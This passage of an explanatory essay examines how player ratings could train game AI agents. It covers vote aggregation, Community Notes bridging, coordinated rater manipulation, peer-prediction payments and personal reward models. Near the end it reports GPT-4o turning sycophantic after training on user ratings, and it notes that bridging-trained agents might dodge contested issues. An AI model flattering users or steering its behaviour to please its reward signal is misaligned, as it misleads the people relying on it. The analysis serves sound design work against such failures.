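Here d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons from each labeller, and δ is the small probability that the guarantee fails. The quantity κ_i is larger when labeller i's comparisons cover the possible behaviours poorly. Quadrupling the number of comparisons from each labeller halves the limit.

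The agent's shortfall from the best total has two parts. One shrinks as the number of labellers, k, grows. The other comes from errors in estimating each labeller's weights and is proportional to k/√n, where n is the number of comparisons each labeller answers. If the number of labellers doubles, each must answer four times as many comparisons to keep the second part from growing. The method therefore suits a small panel better than a crowd of players, most of whom, like Cobot's raters, would give only a few ratings.

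The guarantee also assumes that each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features, and that the agent can adjust each feature independently. The second assumption fails for the two shopkeepers, since the faster one is always ruder. When the agent can adjust features independently, the algorithm in effect takes a majority vote on whether to have more or less of each one, and nobody has a reason to lie in such a vote.

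Like any majority vote, the algorithm ignores how strongly people feel. The welfare guarantee therefore depends on the median being close to the average.

Other researchers have designed payments that make honesty worthwhile. In a common version, players state how many coins an option is worth to them, and anyone whose statement changes the result pays for the loss this causes everyone else. This is easier in a game than in most RLHF because a game has its own currency, but it doesn't stop a guild from lying together. In the shopkeeper example, B was worth 380 coins a day to its supporters and cost other players 480. If each of the 60 guild members claims to gain 10 coins instead of 5, B's total rises to 680. B then wins, but no single member's claim changes the result, so nobody pays.

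### Bridging on X

A bridging rule makes a group's size matter less by looking for approval from people who usually disagree. The best-studied example is Community Notes, which began as Birdwatch in 2021. Volunteers write notes to correct or explain misleading posts on X, and others rate each note 1 (helpful), 0.5 (somewhat helpful) or 0 (not helpful). Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, predict each rating as follows:

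predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

μ is the overall average, i_u is how lenient the rater is, and i_n is the note's own score. The last term multiplies the rater's viewpoint by the note's, so it is positive when they are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. Nobody tells the system who holds which view. It estimates all these numbers from the ratings, and X's basic rule is to publish a note if i_n reaches 0.40.

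The fit penalises large values, at 0.15 times the square of i_n but only 0.03 times the square of f_n. Explaining approval by a shared viewpoint therefore incurs a smaller penalty than explaining it by a high score. Suppose a game used this system to rate a guard's new habit of searching every cart. Red players have a viewpoint of +1 and Blue players −1, and the first two terms together contribute 0.2 to every rating.

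If 1,000 Red players give the habit a 1 and no Blue player rates it, the score and the viewpoint have to add up to the remaining 0.8. If all of it goes into the score, the penalty is 0.096. The smallest penalty is 0.016, with a score of 0.13 and a viewpoint of 0.67. That score is far below 0.40 and would be the same with 10,000 Red players. If 50 Red and 50 Blue players approve, a positive viewpoint would improve the predictions for one side and worsen them for the other, so the best fit has a viewpoint of zero and a score close to 0.8.

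The protection is weaker against a group with milder views. If the Red players' viewpoint were +0.4, their approval alone would produce a score of 0.44. X would still not publish the note, because it also requires a note's viewpoint to be between −0.5 and 0.5, and this note's would be 0.89.

Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, tested the method in surveys of Twitter users. In December 2021, people who saw notes chosen by bridging were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet than people who saw no note. People who saw notes that at least 84% of raters had called helpful were 22% less likely to agree. The researchers used this survey to choose their algorithm, so it may overstate the chosen algorithm's effect. A new survey in April 2022 found a 26% reduction. In a separate experiment on the live site, people who saw notes were 25–34% less likely to like or retweet the post.

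### How much goes unpublished

X published 91,670 of 857,256 notes written between November 2025 and August 2026, or 10.7%, according to Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*. One reason is that the penalty on scores acts like nine extra ratings of no help. A note with k ratings gets this score:

i_n = r × k / (k + 9)

r is how far the ratings exceed what the other terms predict, on average. If r is 0.8, nine ratings are enough to reach 0.40, but if r is 0.5, it takes 36. Laprevotte examined 529,847 notes that failed only because of their scores and found that 34% had good enough ratings but too few of them. Many will never get more. Among the older notes in this group, 44% received no ratings from established raters after the first day.

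*Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) reports that published notes took an average of 21.7 hours to appear, with a median of 6.2 hours. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that 30.2% of the notes displayed between November 2022 and July 2024 later disappeared.

Ratings have not kept up with notes. From late 2025 to early 2026, the number of notes rose by 59% while ratings per note fell by 35%, according to *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026), so the total number of ratings grew by only about 3%. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) shows that contributors also concentrate on a small share of the content.

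A game company that retrains an agent every week could accept a one-day delay. Having no verdict on nine tenths of the agent's behaviour would be a bigger problem, particularly for obscure quests that few people see. Developers could use the score as the reward signal instead of applying a pass mark, but behaviour with few ratings would still score close to zero, however good it was.

Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, propose reducing the number of ratings needed by giving more weight to better raters. They add a term for each rater that measures how closely that person's ratings follow quality.

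Laprevotte instead proposes publishing a note if its ratings are at least as strong as those of five notes that X has already published. The note must match them on eight measures, including support, opposition and the number of raters on each side. Each rating's weight is capped, and the note must still qualify after a hypothetical hostile rating is added. In a replay of X's data, the rule would have published 35,945 additional notes, raising the total by 39%. When X showed notes to randomly chosen raters, 85.8% of their ratings of the additional notes were "helpful", compared with 90.8% for all the notes that X published.

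### Resistance to coordinated raters

Dishonest ratings are also an obstacle. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's published code on simulated raters. When about 12% of raters marked down every helpful note they saw, no helpful notes were published. When about 20% did this only to notes from one side, they suppressed all of that side's helpful notes without affecting the other side's. If the honest raters were polarised or chose to rate mainly notes from one side, as few as 5% could be enough.

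X removes raters who often disagree with the final verdict, but this filter failed once there were enough saboteurs to change the verdicts. The filters in SafetyMix had the same weakness. Even with only honest raters, more than 40% of helpful notes stayed unpublished in most of the simulations.

Promoting a bad note is harder, because it takes approval from both sides. Attackers can fake that approval with accounts that pretend to hold opposing views. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Stanford and X, examined notes with at least ten ratings and a score below the median. Up to 10.7% of them could have passed the threshold with fewer than ten false ratings. The estimated cost was about $30 a note, mostly for accounts with verified phone numbers.

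They also found that a "not helpful" rating can occasionally raise a note's score. The system in effect arranges the ratings by the raters' viewpoints, draws a line through them, and uses the line's height at the neutral point as the score. If nearly all the raters are on one side of neutral, a low rating from the far end of that side can tilt the line and raise it at the neutral point.

These calculations cover the core formula, and X has added several safeguards:

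- It asks selected contributors for ratings, recalculates the score from those alone, and blocks the note if the two scores differ too much. If it sampled 1% of contributors, an attacker would need about 100 times as many accounts.
- It recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters.
- It requires at least four helpful ratings from each side.
- It looks for accounts that rate together, and can discard their ratings.
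- It holds a successful note back for a short time to gather more ratings.

Making sabotage harder can make promotion easier. When Laprevotte added the precedent rule to X's system, one established account could suppress 5.6% of the notes it targeted, down from 24.4%, but five accounts could promote 17.7% of theirs, up from 4.0%. A game developer has to decide which error is worse. For a healer, wrongly rewarding bad care may do more harm than failing to reward good care.

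### Whether a game's factions are stable enough

Bridging works only if people's past disagreements predict who will disagree next time. On X, the main division is between left and right, which changes slowly. In a game, however, players switch guilds, and an update can turn allies into competitors. Suppose two rival guilds, Red and Blue, form an alliance in June. A system that learned their viewpoints in May would still treat their joint approval as agreement between opponents. Two guilds could also pose as opponents by voting against each other on things they don't care about.

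Players in opposing factions may also share an interest. Red and Blue miners may both approve of a shopkeeper who overpays for ore, at the expense of players who don't mine. A single viewpoint number for each player can't represent both the division between factions and the one between miners and non-miners.

Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, found a similar problem on X. They fitted the formula to 212.9 million ratings and found a second division among raters, which they interpret as trust in institutions. Adding it to the formula reduced prediction error by 6%, while adding a third division reduced it by only another 0.3%. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided people politically, X published 71.5% of those that also divided them least on the second measure, and 11.7% of those that divided them most. Some of the unpublished notes may have been less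 helpful, since their scores stayed low when the researchers included the second division.

Small communities are short of raters. Greek notes had a median of 19 ratings, compared with 37 for all notes, and X published 7.8% of them, compared with 10.9% overall. The gap in publication rates disappeared after the researchers adjusted for the number of ratings. A game server with few active players could have the same problem even if those players agreed.

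Bridging also gives each side a veto. If the guard starts protecting newcomers from a guild that robs them, the robbers can vote against the change and prevent it from earning credit. An agent trained on bridging scores would have a reason to avoid contested matters. On X, 27.2% of notes about scams were published, but only 6.7% of notes about immigration were.

A company could test its factions before relying on them by estimating each player's viewpoint from one month's ratings and checking how well these estimates predict who will disagree the next month. If the predictions are poor, agreement between the supposed opponents means little.

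### Paying for honest answers

Medians and bridging change how much a rating affects the agent. Peer prediction instead pays players so that honest ratings earn the most, even when nobody knows the right answer. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005) proposed it in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*. The developer uses one player's rating to predict another player's rating of the same agent, then pays the first player according to the prediction's accuracy.

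Suppose half of all healers are good. Good healers please 90% of players, and bad ones please 30%. If a healer pleased one player, there is a 75% chance that the same healer pleased another. If it displeased the first player, the chance is 37.5%. The developer pays this many coins, where the result is 1 if the second player gives a thumbs up and 0 otherwise:

payment = 100 × (1 − (result − predicted chance)²)

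| First player's rating | Coins if the second gives a thumbs up | Coins if the second gives a thumbs down | Average for a pleased player | Average for a displeased player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up | 93.8 | 43.8 | 81.3 | 62.5 |
| Thumbs down | 60.9 | 85.9 | 67.2 | 76.6 |

If the second player is honest, players earn more on average by rating honestly, with a thumbs up if they are pleased and a thumbs down if they are displeased. Unlike the Tribunal's payments for matching the majority, this scheme accounts for how common each answer is.

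But if everyone ignores the healer and always gives a thumbs up, each player earns 93.8 coins, compared with an average of 79.4 for honest ratings. They don't need a secret agreement, since the habit can spread once some players notice that it pays. The developer also has to know the percentages, and players have to believe roughly the same ones.

*Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) proposes a remedy for empty agreement. Two players' reward is how often they agree about the same item minus how often they agree about different items. Players who always give a thumbs up agree in both cases, so they earn nothing. In the healer example, honest players agree 70% of the time about the same healer and 52% of the time about different ones, so their reward is 0.18. Colluding players can still earn more than honest ones by rating healers on something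 irrelevant. If they approve of every healer whose name begins with a letter from A to M, and half the healers have such names, they always agree about the same healer and agree half the time about different ones, for a reward of 0.50.

The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec introduced in *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004), was designed for questions of opinion. It asks people for their own answer and for a prediction of how many others will give each answer. They earn points for accurate predictions and for giving an answer that turns out to be more common than people predicted:

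points for an answer = ln(actual share / average predicted share)

Suppose 60 of 200 players, or 30%, say a guard is too harsh, but the average prediction, taken as a geometric mean, was 20%. Their answer scores ln(30/20), or 0.41 points. The other answer was predicted at 80% but chosen by only 70%, so it loses 0.13 points. Because a minority can score higher than the majority, this method suits questions of taste better than rewarding agreement does.

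The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence about others. A player who finds the guard too harsh will usually expect more people to agree than other players do, and so will expect that answer to be more common than the average prediction. Prelec proved that, in a large group, answering honestly is then a player's best strategy if everyone else is honest. This doesn't hold if some players coordinate. If 60 guild accounts also call the guard too harsh, that answer's share rises to 46%. With the average prediction still at 20%, its reward roughly doubles to 0.84 points.

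Both methods adjust g_i, the reward for the act of rating, but that reward must also outweigh the player's stake in the agent. A miner who earns five extra coins every day from a gullible shopkeeper won't tell the truth for a single payment of 20. Larger payments would strengthen the incentive for honesty but also attract more people who rate only for the money.

### Agents that learn only from their own player

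A developer can also limit whom a rating affects. If each player has a separate reward model, a griefer who rewards a healer for letting people die spoils only the griefer's own healer. A guild then gains nothing by voting together, and a player who wants more jokes doesn't have to outvote anyone. Cobot had an early version of this, with a separate policy for each resident.

Since one player supplies few ratings, a personal model usually has to start from a shared one. A simple way to combine them is:

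setting = (n × own estimate + m × shared estimate) / (n + m)

Here n is the number of ratings from this player, and m is the number of ratings the shared estimate counts as. Suppose the shared companion makes 3 jokes an hour, one player's ratings suggest 8, and m is 20. The player's companion makes 4 jokes an hour after 5 ratings and 6.75 after 60. With a smaller m, the companion adapts faster but reacts more to mistaken ratings. A brigade can still influence newcomers' companions through the shared estimate.

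The main drawback of a personal model is that if its player rewards flattery or encouragement to keep playing all night, no other player's ratings counteract that. GPT-4o became sycophantic after OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its training, and a companion trained on one player's ratings could become more so. The developer could keep some standards, such as honesty about risks, outside the personal model and let players adjust only matters like humour and tone.

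Characters that everyone shares can't be fully personalised. If ten players are standing at the gate, the guard has to make one decision for all of them about whether to let the stranger in. A shopkeeper could pay each customer a different price, but a miner could then train the shopkeeper to overpay, and the extra money would raise prices for everybody. Personal models are safe only for behaviour that affects nobody but the player who trained it.

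### Caps, delays and review

A developer can cap how much one account or group influences a shared character. A limit of 50 ratings per person would have given Cobot's User M no more influence than any of the 14 next most active raters. In the shopkeeper vote, the guild's 60 votes decided the result. Capping the whole guild at 20 votes would let A win by 120 to 100.

A group cap encourages the guild to split into three smaller ones, which would recover all 60 votes. The developer could group players by whom they trade and fight alongside instead of by official membership, but this might group people who have no agreement with each other. Caps also reduce the influence of honest groups. If 60 newcomers belong to a beginners' guild and the guard mistreats all of them, their complaints would count as only 20.

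Delaying updates gives other players time to respond. Suppose ordinary players cast 60 votes for A and 40 for B each day, and a brigade adds 140 votes for B on the first day. B leads by 180 to 60 after that day, but the vote is tied at 420 after seven days, and A leads by 480 to 460 after eight. The delay also gives staff time to investigate the burst. However, delay works only against a brief campaign, since a guild that casts 30 votes for B every day would keep B ahead. It also leaves a harmful agent in service for longer. A developer could suspend an agent soon after complaints arrive and still wait to train on them, but griefers could then get a good agent suspended with false complaints.

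Finally, developers can use ratings to choose which recordings a person reviews, instead of using them as the reward signal. A run of thumbs down on a healer would send the recordings to a reviewer, and only the reviewer's label would go into the training data. This keeps false ratings from training the agent directly. The reviewer can also pass along complaints that aren't about the agent, like those in the Helldivers 2 protest.

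Staff review takes time and labour. If players flag 10,000 incidents a day, 500 of them real problems, and staff can review 1,000 chosen at random, they will find about 50 of the real problems. They could find more by starting with incidents that players from different factions had flagged. Attackers can also hide a real problem by flooding the queue with false reports. Reviewers can check whether a healer ignored a wounded player, but if an agent is trained only on their labels for something like a companion's humour, it learns the reviewers' taste instead of the players'.
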